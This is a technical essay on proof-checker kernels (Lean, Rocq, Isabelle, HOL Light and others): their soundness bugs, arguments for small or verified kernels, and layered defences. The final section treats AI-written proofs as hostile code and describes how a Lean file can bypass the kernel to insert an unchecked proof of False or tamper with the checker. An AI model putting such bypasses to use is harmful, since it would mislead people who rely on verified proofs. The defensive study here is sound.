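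The 36 entries are not all independent kernels, although they are written in many languages, including COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly. Two are versions of the official kernel, and others are variants of a single program. Lean Kernel Arena lists nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda, while kiota's author says that kiota is not one. Using a different language also doesn't guarantee different bugs, since six entries in five languages accept the same invalid proof.

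The lack of a clear specification may also lead authors to repeat each other's mistakes. The checker nanoda at first accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. Breitner agreed that nobody could use this to prove False, but still thought nanoda should follow the official kernel, because there was little else to use as a specification. Bailey added the missing check the same day. In February Breitner asked whether the specification was just the official kernel, including its odd corner cases. If it is, a kernel's author can pass every test by copying the official kernel's behaviour, but may also copy an undiscovered bug.

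Checking everything twice takes little computing time. According to Lean Kernel Arena, the exported file for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long, and the fastest entry checks it in 63 seconds of processor time. Bailey thinks nanoda is faster than the official kernel partly because it does only one thing and can use simpler data structures. Since at least June 2025, an automated workflow has run nanoda on each new tagged version of Mathlib. Bauer's complaint about Coq, that people simply recompile the source with the system's own kernel, is therefore no longer quite true of Mathlib. Comparator, the Lean developers' tool for checking untrusted proofs, at first used only the official kernel, though the Lean Language Reference says that adding others would be easy.

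### The record in March 2026

De Moura also appealed to Lean's record in his March post. He claimed that every soundness bug found in the kernel was in its extension layers, the parts built on top of the core logic, and that at least one kernel had caught each bug. If this pattern held, the core would be the safest part of the kernel, and a second implementation would help most with the extensions.

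These claims were about the bugs known at the time, when far fewer people and programs had attacked the kernels than had by the end of the summer. On 28 July, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug in how the official kernel handled nested inductive types. Nanoda did not have that bug, but Ramana Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

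## The view that the kernel should contain less

Lawrence Paulson, who began developing Isabelle in the 1980s, drew a different lesson from Kumar's proof, that Lean keeps too much in its kernel. He made this argument on his blog, Machine Logic, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, where he also wrote that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle. Isabelle and HOL Light also let users define nested inductive types, the feature that contained the official kernel's bug, but they construct these types outside the kernel and prove that each construction works. A programming mistake there therefore makes a proof fail instead of letting a false theorem through.

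Paulson connects large kernels with stored proofs, which he had called unnecessary earlier in the year in *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson 2026). Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so no later result can depend on which one it stored. De Bruijn saw the need for such a rule, since otherwise the value of x/y could depend on how someone had proved that y is not zero. Storing proofs also gives designers a reason to enlarge the kernel. If a construction takes thousands of small steps, the stored proof must contain them all, whereas a kernel that carries out the construction itself needs only a short term.

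If a system doesn't store its proofs, a second kernel such as nanoda has nothing to check. HOL systems can record their proofs when someone wants a second check, and OpenTheory is a format for exchanging them. But Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, wrote on the Isabelle mailing list that the system would need some reforms before such an export fitted well.

### What five kernels contain

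Metamath's verifier has one basic operation, which substitutes expressions for the variables in a statement it already has. Everything else, including the rules of logic and the axioms of set theory, comes from the file it reads. HOL Light's kernel has a fixed logic with ten inference rules, such as the rule that a = b and b = c give a = c. It also has three axioms and one rule each for defining new constants and new types. Isabelle's kernel implements a general framework in which HOL is one of several logics. It is larger than HOL Light's, partly because it includes type classes and a procedure for matching rules to goals.

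Rocq and Lean have much richer type systems. Their types belong to numbered universe levels, because a type of all types that contained itself would lead to a contradiction. The kernel has to compare these levels. Both systems also rely heavily on inductive types. According to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, every concrete type in Lean's library except the universes is an inductive type.

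| | Metamath | HOL Light | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | Substitution | Ten inference rules | Rules of a general framework, plus HOL's axioms | Typing and computation rules | Typing and computation rules |
| Approximate size in lines | 300 (Python verifier) | Under 500 | Several thousand | Over 10,000 | Under 5,000 (nanoda) |
| Inductive types | Derived | Derived | Derived | Built in | Built in |
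| Recursive functions | Derived | Derived | Derived | Built in, with a termination check | Translated into built-in recursors |
| Universe levels | None | None | None | Built in | Built in |
| Modules | None | None | Outside the inference kernel | Built in | Outside the kernel |
| Fast arithmetic | Derived | Derived | Derived | Built in | Built in |

The line counts are a rough guide, since the programs are written in different languages and nanoda is counted in place of Lean's official kernel. The rows below them matter more to Paulson's argument. "Derived" means that ordinary proofs, checked by the kernel, establish the feature.

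*50 years of proof assistants* recounts that the designers of Rocq's logic added inductive definitions to an earlier system, the calculus of constructions, and that the result is essentially the formalism of both Rocq and Lean. They did so because the earlier system could represent the natural numbers as functions, but users could not prove the principle of induction for them. HOL avoids this difficulty because one of its axioms supplies an infinite type, from which programs outside the kernel can build the numbers and then other data types.

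### A tree made of lists of trees

Suppose a user wants trees in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. In Lean, the definition takes two lines:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A leaf is a node with an empty list. The definition is nested because `Tree` appears inside another inductive type, `List`. Joachim Breitner, who later opened the Lean Kernel Arena, had assumed that the elaborator removed such nesting before the kernel saw it. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, describes reading the source code and finding that the kernel does this itself. It makes a private copy of `List` that can hold only trees:

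```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | empty : TreeList
  | add : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

This is a mutual definition, in which two types refer to each other. The kernel now applies its usual checks for inductive types, which *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* lists. Each constructor must have the same parameters as the type and must produce an item of that type. Its other arguments must have genuine types, whose universe levels are not too high. No constructor may take, for example, a function whose input is a `Tree`, because such definitions can lead to a contradiction.

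Finally, the kernel generates the recursors and changes `TreeList` back to `List Tree` wherever it appears, so users never see the copy. More complicated definitions need more copies. If the nodes held arrays, the kernel would have to copy both `Array` and `List`, because Lean defines arrays in terms of lists. The Lean Language Reference notes that in the July bug, the kernel did not fully handle type parameters that no constructor uses, so some of them could bypass the type checker.

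A HOL system has to make the same trees out of types it already has. One way is to give each node an address, which lists the turns that lead to it from the root. The root's address is the empty list, its first child has address [0], and the first child of its second child has address [1, 0]. A tree can then be a set of addresses. If the root has two children and the second of these has one child, the set is:

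```
{ [], [0], [1], [1, 0] }
```

A set of addresses represents a tree if it is finite, contains the root, and contains the parent and earlier siblings of every node in it. The construction then has five steps:

1. Prove that at least one set meets these conditions. The set containing only the root does.
2. Use HOL's rule for new types to create `Tree`, whose items correspond exactly to the sets that meet the conditions. The rule requires the theorem from step 1, because HOL does not allow empty types.
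3. Define `node`. Given a list of trees, it puts 0 in front of every address in the first tree, 1 in front of every address in the second, and so on, then combines the results and adds the root.
4. Prove that every tree comes from exactly one list of trees, and that induction over trees is valid.
5. Prove that users can define a function on trees by stating how its value at a node follows from its values at the subtrees.

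HOL Light and Isabelle include packages that carry out more general constructions automatically, so users do not have to do this by hand. Nobody has to trust those packages. For example, if a programmer forgot the condition about earlier siblings, the new type would include the set { [], [1] }, which has a second child but no first. No list of trees produces that set, so the proof in step 4 would fail and reveal the mistake.

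### Translating first and checking afterwards

Lean could keep its inductive types but handle nesting outside the kernel. In *kernel extension*, Breitner (2024) suggested a way to do this. The elaborator would write the mutual definition of `Tree` and `TreeList`, which the kernel would check as usual. The elaborator would then propose replacing `TreeList` with `List Tree`, and supply matching replacements for its constructors and recursor. The kernel would have to check that these replacements had the right types, that the recursor still computed the same results, and that no definition depended on itself. It would no longer need the code that makes copies such as `TreeList`.

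Mario Carneiro, who wrote Lean4Lean, replied that he would love to see nested types removed from the kernel. He had already found that the mutual definition could be simplified again, into a single type with a label that distinguishes trees from lists of trees. But the replacement step worried him because it would give the kernel new equations to compute with, and badly chosen equations could make a calculation run forever. Breitner had given only an informal argument, and Carneiro wanted a precise description of any such extension and ideally a proof of its soundness. Breitner agreed that the idea was only a beginning. His project lean-inductive-models takes the same general approach, translating definitions into simpler ones and checking the translation.

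Arthur Adjedj, who was experimenting with Lean's kernel, preferred to extend the existing code to accept more kinds of nested types. He told Breitner that this would add little to the trusted base as long as the translation did not produce a badly formed type, because the kernel makes all its important checks after translating the definition into a mutual one. The July bug met that condition and still caused harm. The translated type was well formed only because the translation had dropped the faulty argument, which the later checks therefore did not examine.

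In October 2024 Breitner wrote that if he had to bet on where someone would find an unsoundness bug, the kernel's handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list. Adjedj agreed and added that the kernel never checks the types of the recursors it generates, so a mistake in generating one would go unnoticed.

### How much the extra features cost, and what they buy

Lean's history supports Paulson to some extent. Adjedj believed that Lean 3 had translated nested and mutual definitions outside the kernel. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. To improve performance, Lean 4 added fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and a built-in way to extract the fields of a structure, and soundness bugs followed. The comparison is not a fair test because Lean 3 was never subjected to the AI searches of 2026, and its clean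 record may partly mean that few people were looking for bugs.

The repairs that followed the July bug are more specific evidence. In August, Lean (2026) listed twelve changes in version 4.33.0 under the heading of kernel soundness and related improvements. Three explicitly concern nested types, including one that stops users from choosing names that clash with the kernel's private copies. The list marks two changes as fixes for soundness bugs that affected users of comparator, the July bug and one involving universe levels. HOL Light's kernel has neither nested types nor universe levels, so neither bug could occur in it. Eleven days later, Lean (2026) closed another gap in the checks on inductive types with version 4.33.1. The checks could miss a forbidden use of the type being defined if it appeared in an argument to a nested type.

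Built-in features do make a system faster and easier to use. If someone defines the size of a tree as one plus the sizes of its subtrees, Lean's kernel can calculate the size of a particular tree directly. In HOL Light, the equation for size is a theorem that the system must apply repeatedly through the kernel's basic rules, which can become very slow. In the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, HOL Light needed about 5,000 processor-hours to check the numerical inequalities.

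Slow calculations also tempt users to bypass the kernel. The Kepler proof included a large enumeration of graphs in Isabelle that ran as generated ML code, which added the code generator and the ML compiler to the trusted base. A small kernel helps less if users regularly need such shortcuts.

Lean users who build a type by hand encounter a related problem. *How to convince Lean a type is inductive?* (jthulhu, January 2026) describes building a type that Lean does not support. The user had proved an induction principle for the type and shown that its functions gave the right results. But in some cases Lean's kernel could not obtain those results by calculation alone, as it would for a built-in type, so proofs had to cite the equations explicitly. Adjedj thought performance was probably the main reason Lean had abandoned its earlier translations, though Breitner replied that at least one of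 the old performance problems should no longer exist in Lean 4. Carneiro remembered the Lean 3 implementation as buggy and incomplete. Those bugs inconvenienced users, but the translation was outside the kernel, so they should not have been able to make the kernel accept a false theorem.

### Isabelle's circular definitions

A proof checker with few inference rules is still unsound if it accepts definitions that contradict each other. Early HOL had this problem, and in 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described another case in Isabelle/HOL. It arose from overloading, which lets a user define one constant separately for different types, such as "zero" for numbers and for matrices. Isabelle also lets users declare a constant first and define it later, so it has to check that no definition depends on itself.

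That check followed links from one constant to another but not links that passed through types. A user could therefore define a type in terms of a constant and then define the constant in terms of the type. This was enough to create a statement that was true exactly when it was false, and so to prove False, even though none of Isabelle's inference rules was wrong.

Kunčar and Popescu repaired the flaw by extending the check to cover both constants and types. Under the extended check, Isabelle accepts a set of definitions only if every chain of dependencies ends. They proved that definitions which pass the check cannot make the logic inconsistent. Isabelle's developers included it in the 2016 release.

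HOL Light was not vulnerable, because it defines each constant when it introduces it. The flaw came from a feature that Isabelle had added to plain HOL, which fits Paulson's preference for leaving features out. But the flaw also means that counting inference rules is a poor way to judge a system. Metamath is an extreme example, because its 300-line verifier treats definitions as axioms, and users rely on a separate tool to check that a new definition in the main library is harmless.

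Makarius Wenzel has proposed comparing proof assistants by the size of their critical code, their programming language, their inference kernel, and their guarantees for definitions. He considers the language at least as important as the kernel in an LCF-style system. He argued that even a kernel proved fully correct would be unreliable if users could access its internal data through an unsafe version of ML. HOL Light once had a weakness of this kind, because older versions of its programming language, OCaml, allowed a program to change text in place, including the name of a constant inside a finished theorem.

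A smaller kernel also takes less work to prove correct. The correctness proof for Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, could start from ten inference rules, while Carneiro's project to verify a Lean kernel has to cover nested types, universe levels and the other features in Lean's column of the table.

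## The view that the checker itself must be proved correct

Lean's designers had seen soundness bugs in Rocq's kernel and set out to build a simpler one. They succeeded until Lean 4 added features and introduced new bugs. *Lean4Lean*, by Mario Carneiro, treats this as a warning against looking at an earlier system and hoping "to do better through sheer force of will". It names three safeguards that do not depend on willpower: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. The third produces a verified checker, one whose code has been formally proved to follow the rules of its logic.

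Tests cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and a second kernel may repeat the first one's mistake. A proof that a checker is correct covers every input, including the strange ones a large AI search would try. If the proof rules out a flaw, the probability b of hitting that flaw is zero, so the number of attempts doesn't matter. But the proof may not cover everything the checker depends on, and verified checkers differ mainly in how much their proofs leave out.

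### Four layers of correctness

A complete correctness theorem for a checker combines four results:

1. The rules: a formal definition of the statements that the logic allows users to derive.
2. Their meaning: a proof that every derivable statement is true in some mathematical model. Since False is not true in the model, nobody can derive it, so the logic is consistent.
3. The algorithm: a proof that whenever the checking function accepts a statement, the rules allow someone to derive it.
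4. The machine code: a proof that the program the processor actually runs gives the same answers as the checking function.

Together, they guarantee that if the running program reports a statement as proved, the statement is true in the model.

One rule, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns "B". The first layer states the rule. The second confirms that B is true whenever both premises are. The code must check that the A in one theorem matches the A in the other, and the third layer's proof would fail if the programmer had left out this check. The fourth layer ensures that the compiler translates the check correctly.

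Flaws can occur at any of these layers. Early HOL's rule for definitions failed at the second layer, because the code correctly implemented a bad rule. Lean's July 2026 bug was at the third, and the errors in the GMP arithmetic library were at the fourth. A project that covers only some layers leaves the others to testing and inspection.

Such a theorem does not require the checker to accept every valid proof, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) presents Carneiro's argument that no algorithm can always decide whether Lean's rules make two expressions equal. Lean's kernel therefore rejects some expressions that the rules would allow. These rejections can annoy users, but they do not let a false theorem through.

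### Milawa and its chain of checkers

Jared Davis built Milawa for his 2009 doctoral thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Milawa resembles Nqthm, the automatic prover that J Moore helped write, but has a small kernel. Its logic is about recursive functions on Lisp data and is much weaker than the logics of HOL, Rocq or Lean.

Milawa's first checker accepts only primitive steps. One of these, called cut, takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" and returns "B or C". If a user has proved "A or B" and wants "B or A", the proof takes two steps:

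1. "Not-A or A" is an axiom.
2. Cut, applied to "A or B" and "not-A or A", gives "B or A".

A more powerful checker could accept the swap as a single step. Before switching to it, Milawa requires a proof, accepted by the current checker, that every statement the new checker accepts can also be proved using only primitive steps.

Davis repeated the process until he had eleven levels. The early levels add shortcuts like the swap, and the later ones add rewriting with conditions and tactics for induction. Each level makes proofs shorter, which makes it practical to prove the next level correct. By the end, Milawa can accept the output of a powerful automatic prover without expanding it into primitive steps.

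This chain alone cannot establish Milawa's soundness, because a flawed first checker might accept a false claim about the second. Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore verified the kernel in a separate proof assistant, HOL4, as described in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015). They formalised Milawa's logic, proved that its theorems are true in a model, and proved that the kernel's roughly 2,000 lines of Lisp follow the logic. Their proof also covers the rule for switching checkers.

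The two then connected this to a proof about Jitawa, a Lisp system verified down to its x86 machine code, so the verification of Milawa covers all four layers. People still have to trust HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and the hardware and operating system.

### Candle and the user's own programs

Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell reimplemented HOL Light as Candle, which they presented in *Candle: A Verified Implementation of HOL Light* (2022). Candle runs on CakeML, a version of the ML programming language. CakeML's developers proved in HOL4 that its compiler produces machine code that behaves as the source program should.

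Wenzel warned about users' own ML programs, which run in the same session as the kernel, so a proof about HOL Light's ten inference rules would not have been enough to prove the checker correct.

Candle's correctness theorem covers the whole session, including the CakeML compiler, which turns each new piece of the user's code into machine code. Whatever the user types, every theorem the system exports is valid in higher-order logic. A user could not, for example, repeat the old OCaml trick of changing a constant's name inside a finished theorem.

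Candle also covers all four layers, but it needs an extra assumption at the second. HOL4 and HOL Light have essentially the same logic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents such a logic from proving its own consistency. The proof therefore assumes that a sufficiently large universe of sets exists. Milawa did not need this assumption because HOL4 is much stronger than Milawa's logic.

The theorem applies to Candle, not to the original HOL Light, which still runs on OCaml. To make switching easier, Candle's developers had it read the same variety of OCaml syntax as HOL Light.

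### MetaRocq and the assumption that computations end

Rocq's kernel is harder to verify because it has to handle inductive types, universe levels and computation. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to formalise Rocq's logic in Rocq itself and verify a checker for it. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues presented the checker in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2019). They reported that about one critical bug had been found in Coq every year, and that many parts of the kernel relied on unstated conditions that later changes could easily break.

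The checker has to run the computations inside a proof to check it, and Rocq accepts a function only if it always finishes. Sozeau and his colleagues therefore needed every computation in a well-typed Rocq expression to stop eventually. This claim implies that Rocq's logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem nobody should expect to prove it within Rocq, and they added it as an axiom instead. They describe this as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base, because users still have to trust the logic but no longer have to trust the checker's code.

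MetaRocq's main achievement is at the third layer. The 2019 paper proves that the checker accepts only what the formal rules allow. The journal version, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), also proves that the checker accepts everything the rules allow. Both papers also verify erasure, a translation that removes types and proofs from a program so that it can run efficiently. These results do not cover the machine code that finally runs.

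The verified checker also lacks parts of the real kernel, including Rocq's module system. It cannot check Rocq's standard library because, according to *Lean4Lean*, it lacks two other features. One is eta-conversion, which treats a function f as equal to the function that sends x to f(x). The other is template polymorphism, an older way of using the same inductive type at different universe levels.

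MetaRocq also assumes, without verifying, that the guard checker has the necessary properties. The guard checker is the part of Rocq's kernel that makes sure recursive functions terminate, and if it accepts the wrong function, users can prove False. *Lean4Lean* notes that guard checking has caused soundness bugs in the past.

### Lean4Lean's progress and gaps

Carneiro took the opposite approach to MetaRocq's by first writing a checker with all of Lean's features and leaving most of the proofs until later. In *Lean4Lean*, he reports that the new checker took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, about 32% longer than the C++ kernel's 44.5 minutes. He mainly blames Lean's compiler for the difference.

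The proofs concern a small set of functions that do most of the checker's work. In simplified form, they are meant to establish that:

```
if inferType(e) returns A,     then e has type A
if isDefEq(s, t) returns true, then the rules make s and t equal
if whnf(e) returns e',         then the rules make e and e' equal
```

The third function simplifies an expression until its outermost part is visible. The second uses the third to compare expressions, and the first uses both.

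Carneiro could not use MetaRocq's assumption that computations end, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed how to build computations that run forever in logics like Lean's. Lean4Lean therefore allows at most 1,000 nested calls between its main functions and stops with an error if a proof needs more. Mathlib stays within the limit. The correctness statements apply only when a function finishes with an answer, so they do not need a termination proof. An adversary can write a proof that makes the checker stop with an error, but the checker does not accept that proof.

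The work exposed a bug in Lean's kernel before much of the proof was finished. The kernel uses a shortcut for constant functions, whose result does not depend on their input. To decide whether the shortcut applies, it checks a stored number that records which variables an expression uses. This number had only 20 bits. If it overflowed, the program printed an error but continued with the value zero, which means "no variables". The kernel could then treat a function as constant when it was not.

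Carneiro found this because he could not prove the lemma that the shortcut was safe. He worked backwards from the failed proof to an exploitable soundness bug, which Lean's developers then fixed. Ordinary use or a typical test would probably not reveal such a bug, since the overflow required a variable numbered above a million.

The repair makes the program crash when the number overflows, which prevents the exploit but does not complete the proof. In the September 2025 text of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro admits that his verification still depends on the assumption that the stored number is always correct, which is false in Lean's logic. Lean's visible definition implies that the number always fits in 20 bits, so it cannot be correct for every expression. The real program never reaches the expressions for which the number would be wrong, but this cannot be proved in Lean's logic.

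At that time, Carneiro had verified only a few of the checker's functions. In a January 2026 keynote on *Lean4Lean*, he reported that he had verified large parts of it. The version of *Lean4Lean* published later in 2026 identifies inductive types as the largest remaining theoretical gap. The checker handles them, including nested ones, but the formal rules do not yet specify what a valid inductive definition adds to the logic. Without that specification, nobody can prove this part of the checker correct.

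The second layer is also incomplete. In his 2019 master's thesis, Carneiro proved on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if a somewhat strengthened form of standard set theory is. That proof does not directly cover nested inductive types and other Lean 4 additions, and nobody has yet formalised it. The thesis also claimed that any two types of the same expression must be equal under Lean's rules, but one of the lemmas in the proof of this claim was wrong. Carneiro still expects the claim to be true. The consistency argument can avoid the claim, but the proof of the checker needs it in some form.

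Broekhoff described Lean's progress in eight stages and placed it at the fifth in January 2025, when a kernel written in Lean already existed. The last three stages, which correspond to the first three layers, are a formal version of the logic, a soundness proof for the kernel and a formal proof of consistency. Even after all eight stages, Lean would not have a proof about machine code. Lean4Lean runs on Lean's runtime, so the memory bug and the GMP errors described earlier could affect it even if every proof about its source code were finished.

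### Metamath Zero

Carneiro had earlier tried to make the logic simple enough that someone could verify everything beneath it. *Metamath Zero: Designing a Theorem Prover Prover* (2020) introduced the system, which, like Metamath, lets users supply their own axioms and has a very small verifier. It keeps the axioms and the statements to prove in one file and the proofs in another, so a sceptical reader needs to study only the first file.

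Metamath Zero's verifier can check Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds, once someone has translated the library into the new format. In 2020, Carneiro aimed to use Metamath Zero itself to prove the verifier correct down to its machine code, so that other systems could rely on it. His speaker biography for a keynote on *Lean4Lean* describes Metamath Zero as a language that can verify the machine code of its own proof checker.

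To use Metamath Zero with Lean, someone would have to translate Lean proofs into it. A bug in the translator could change the meaning of a statement, but it could not make the verifier accept an invalid proof. But if the translator adds Lean's rules for inductive types as axioms, a mistake in those axioms is just as dangerous as a mistake in Lean's kernel.

### Why verified checkers are routine for SAT solvers

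A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and mathematicians have used them to settle combinatorial problems. If a solver finds suitable values, anyone can test them. If it reports that none exist, it can also output a certificate, which is a formal proof that a separate program can check.

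For example, no values of a and b satisfy all four of these clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not-b
3. not-a or b
4. not-a or not-b

In a common certificate format called LRAT, a solver can prove this in two lines, with a written as 1 and b as 2:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only a, and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, the checker supposes that a is false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true, and clause 2 requires b to be false, so a must be true. The second line adds an empty clause, which cannot be satisfied, and cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Since a is true, clause 3 requires b to be true and clause 4 requires b to be false. The original formula therefore has no solution.

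Yong Kiam Tan, Marijn Heule and Magnus Myreen verified a checker for such certificates in *cake_lpr: Verified Propagation Redundancy Checking in CakeML* (2021). The checker accepts LRAT and a more powerful format that can make certificates much shorter. The proof covers the machine code, because cake_lpr uses the same verified compiler as Candle. If the program reports that the formula in the input file has no solution, the formula has none, provided the machine matches its formal description.

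All four layers are easier here than for Lean. The meaning of a formula is a truth table, so HOL4 can prove the second layer without extra assumptions. The algorithm reads a list of clauses and follows the solver's references, without having to simplify programs, compare universe levels or decide whether a recursive definition is safe. The certificate is plain data, so no user code runs beside the checker. The format rarely changes, so the developers do not have to keep redoing the proof.

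Verified SAT checking has become part of ordinary proof work. Lean's `bv_decide` tactic proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits by calling a SAT solver and checking its certificate with a checker that Lean's developers verified in Lean. For speed, the tactic runs this checker as compiled code, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. The proof of cake_lpr, by contrast, includes the machine code, so "verified" can refer to quite different guarantees.

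### How far each proof reaches

| Project | Formal rules | True in a model | Algorithm | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Complete | Proved in HOL4 | Proved | Proved |
| Candle | Complete | Proved, assuming a large enough universe of sets | Proved | Proved |
| MetaRocq | Most of Rocq's logic | Termination assumed, which implies consistency | Proved for the covered features | Not covered |
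| Lean4Lean | Inductive types unfinished | Partial proof on paper | Large parts proved by January 2026 | Not covered |
| Metamath Zero | Complete | Depends on the user's axioms | Part of the stated aim | Part of the stated aim |
| cake_lpr | Complete | Proved in HOL4 | Proved | Proved |

The projects that reach machine code have simpler logics than Rocq and Lean, and all three rely on HOL4. The most popular systems for AI-written proofs have the least complete guarantees. It may still be possible to verify their logics, since MetaRocq already handles universe levels and most forms of inductive type, which are among the hardest parts.

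### Is the proof worth its cost?

Verifying a kernel takes much longer than writing a new one. Carneiro released the first version of his Lean4Lean paper in March 2024, and the version published in 2026 still lacks a formal account of inductive types. A large team might have moved faster, but some of what remains is open research.

Some of the verification work can be reused, however. Candle and cake_lpr both use the CakeML compiler, so their developers did not have to verify a compiler again. AI systems may also reduce the work by writing the proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose for safety-critical software in general.

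If a checker has a soundness bug, the statement that it is correct is false, so any accepted proof of that statement must be spurious. Using AI to run a large search for such a proof is therefore most likely to mislead people when the checker is unsound, which is when they most need a warning. Checking the proof in a different system reduces the danger, because a spurious proof would then have to exploit a flaw in that system. Milawa and Candle are better protected than Lean4Lean because their developers proved them correct in HOL4. Carneiro is proving Lean4Lean correct in Lean, so the proof also needs to pass nanoda or another separate kernel.

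A second objection is that verification makes a kernel harder to change. If Lean's kernel had been verified, its developers would have had to update the proof for any of the twelve changes in version 4.33.0 that affected it, perhaps while an exploitable bug remained open. MetaRocq has a similar problem because Rocq's developers are reorganising how the kernel handles universe polymorphism, which MetaRocq still has to cover.

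Candle's developers showed that a verified kernel can still gain features. In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (2023), Abrahamsson and Myreen added a kernel function that made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster, and they extended the soundness proof to cover it. Carneiro sees future changes to Lean's kernel as a reason to verify it, because he wants to use Lean4Lean to justify each change before users depend on it. Developers could also release an urgent repair first and complete the proof afterwards, as long as they tell users which version the proof covers.

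The most serious objection is that most Lean users run the C++ kernel, and a proof about Lean4Lean would not apply to it directly. Carneiro answers that the two programs do the same things in the same order, so most oddities he finds in one also appear in the other. The 20-bit overflow, for example, appears in both because they use the same data structure for expressions. But the C++ code could still contain a bug that Lean4Lean does not have. Users who want the proof's guarantee would have to run Lean4Lean too, which would take about an hour for Mathlib at the speed Carneiro measured.

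### Where the proofs stop and where the bugs were

Several soundness bugs occurred in parts of the checkers that the verification projects had not yet covered. The July 2026 bug and the gap that Lean closed with version 4.33.1 were both in nested inductive types, which Lean4Lean's formal rules still do not describe. Rocq's guard checker, which MetaRocq leaves unverified, has also had soundness bugs.

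Kumar's July proof also exploited a bug in nanoda. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda did not verify the type name in a projection, the expression that extracts a field from a structure. Carneiro had found projections the hardest kind of expression to translate into his formal rules. Translating one requires knowing the type of the structure, which nanoda failed to check properly.

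This pattern does not prove that verification would have prevented the bugs. People tend to leave the hardest parts until last, and those parts would probably contain more bugs anyway. Universe levels are also an exception to the pattern, since both MetaRocq and Lean4Lean include them in their formal rules. Nobody has proved that Lean's official kernel follows those rules, and version 4.33.0 fixed a soundness bug in how it handled universe levels.

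The 20-bit overflow is stronger evidence because it shows how an attempted proof can reveal a bug. Lean's arithmetic provides another example. To prove that fast addition is safe, Carneiro had to make Lean4Lean check that any definition named `Nat.add` satisfies the usual equations, such as a + 0 = a. According to *Lean4Lean*, the official kernel assumes this without checking. That is technically unsound, although exploiting it would require replacing Lean's most basic library file, which Lean does not support.

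Candle avoids the gap in inductive types because, like HOL Light, it builds them outside the kernel. Kumar is a co-author of Candle and exposed Lean's July bug, so he is not a neutral judge between the two designs. But his example supports Paulson's argument for small kernels as well as Carneiro's for verified ones, since the features Candle leaves out of its kernel are the ones that have been hardest to verify in Lean4Lean.

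## The view that AI proofs should be handled as hostile code

People who treat proof checking as a security problem think a proof from an AI model needs the same precautions as a program from a stranger. A Lean file can contain programs that run as soon as someone compiles it or opens it in an editor. Candle's correctness proof covers any program that a user runs alongside the kernel, but Lean has no such proof. Their first worry is therefore the software around the kernel, because an untrusted file could tamper with it so that a bad proof never reaches the kernel.

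Lean's reference manual classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, even if no harm is intended. It defines malicious code as code that goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. It calls a proof attempt honest if the goal is a valid proof, even if the tactics contain bugs.

### What a file can do while Lean is checking it

Lean stores everything it has accepted in a data structure called the environment. When a proof cites an earlier theorem, Lean looks it up there without checking it again. Theorems normally enter the environment only after the kernel checks them, but a metaprogram can also edit the environment directly. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a few lines of code could add a "theorem" stating False that the kernel had never checked. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed none for it.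 Kevin Buzzard, who was planning a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked what he could do if someone accused him of cheating like that.

Mario Carneiro replied that he had known about this for some time. He did not consider it a soundness bug, because the file bypasses the kernel rather than getting it to accept a false proof. Lean 3 did not allow this, since its environment was a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4 the environment is ordinary Lean data, which gives users much more control over the system. Carneiro suggested thinking of proof assistants as "proof compilers", which turn readable files into low-level proofs, and leaving the checking to a small program that runs in a separate process.

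A file can also attack the computer. Joachim Breitner pointed out in the same discussion that code with full access to the machine could replace the kernel with a tampered copy. Niels Voss added in Rute's forum thread *A better Lean checker* (2025) that a file could install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs from then on.

### Four levels of checking

The manual describes four checks, from the weakest to the strongest. Each keeps the protections of the ones before it.

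| Check | What it reads | What it newly rules out | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks | The file open in the editor | Unfinished proofs of this theorem, accidental bugs in tactics | Honest authors of imported files, no unsound axioms |
| Printed axioms | The axioms behind the theorem and everything it depends on | `sorry` in an earlier lemma, extra axioms | Honest authors of imported files |
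| lean4checker | The compiled files that Lean saves when it builds a project | Theorems that bypassed the kernel, bugs in how Lean passes declarations to it | Well-formed compiled files, an uncompromised computer, no tampering with the statement's meaning |
| comparator | A trusted statement and an exported copy of the proof | Deliberate deception and, with a second kernel, bugs in only one kernel | The trusted statement, Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code, at least one correct kernel |

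With all four, the user also has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should.

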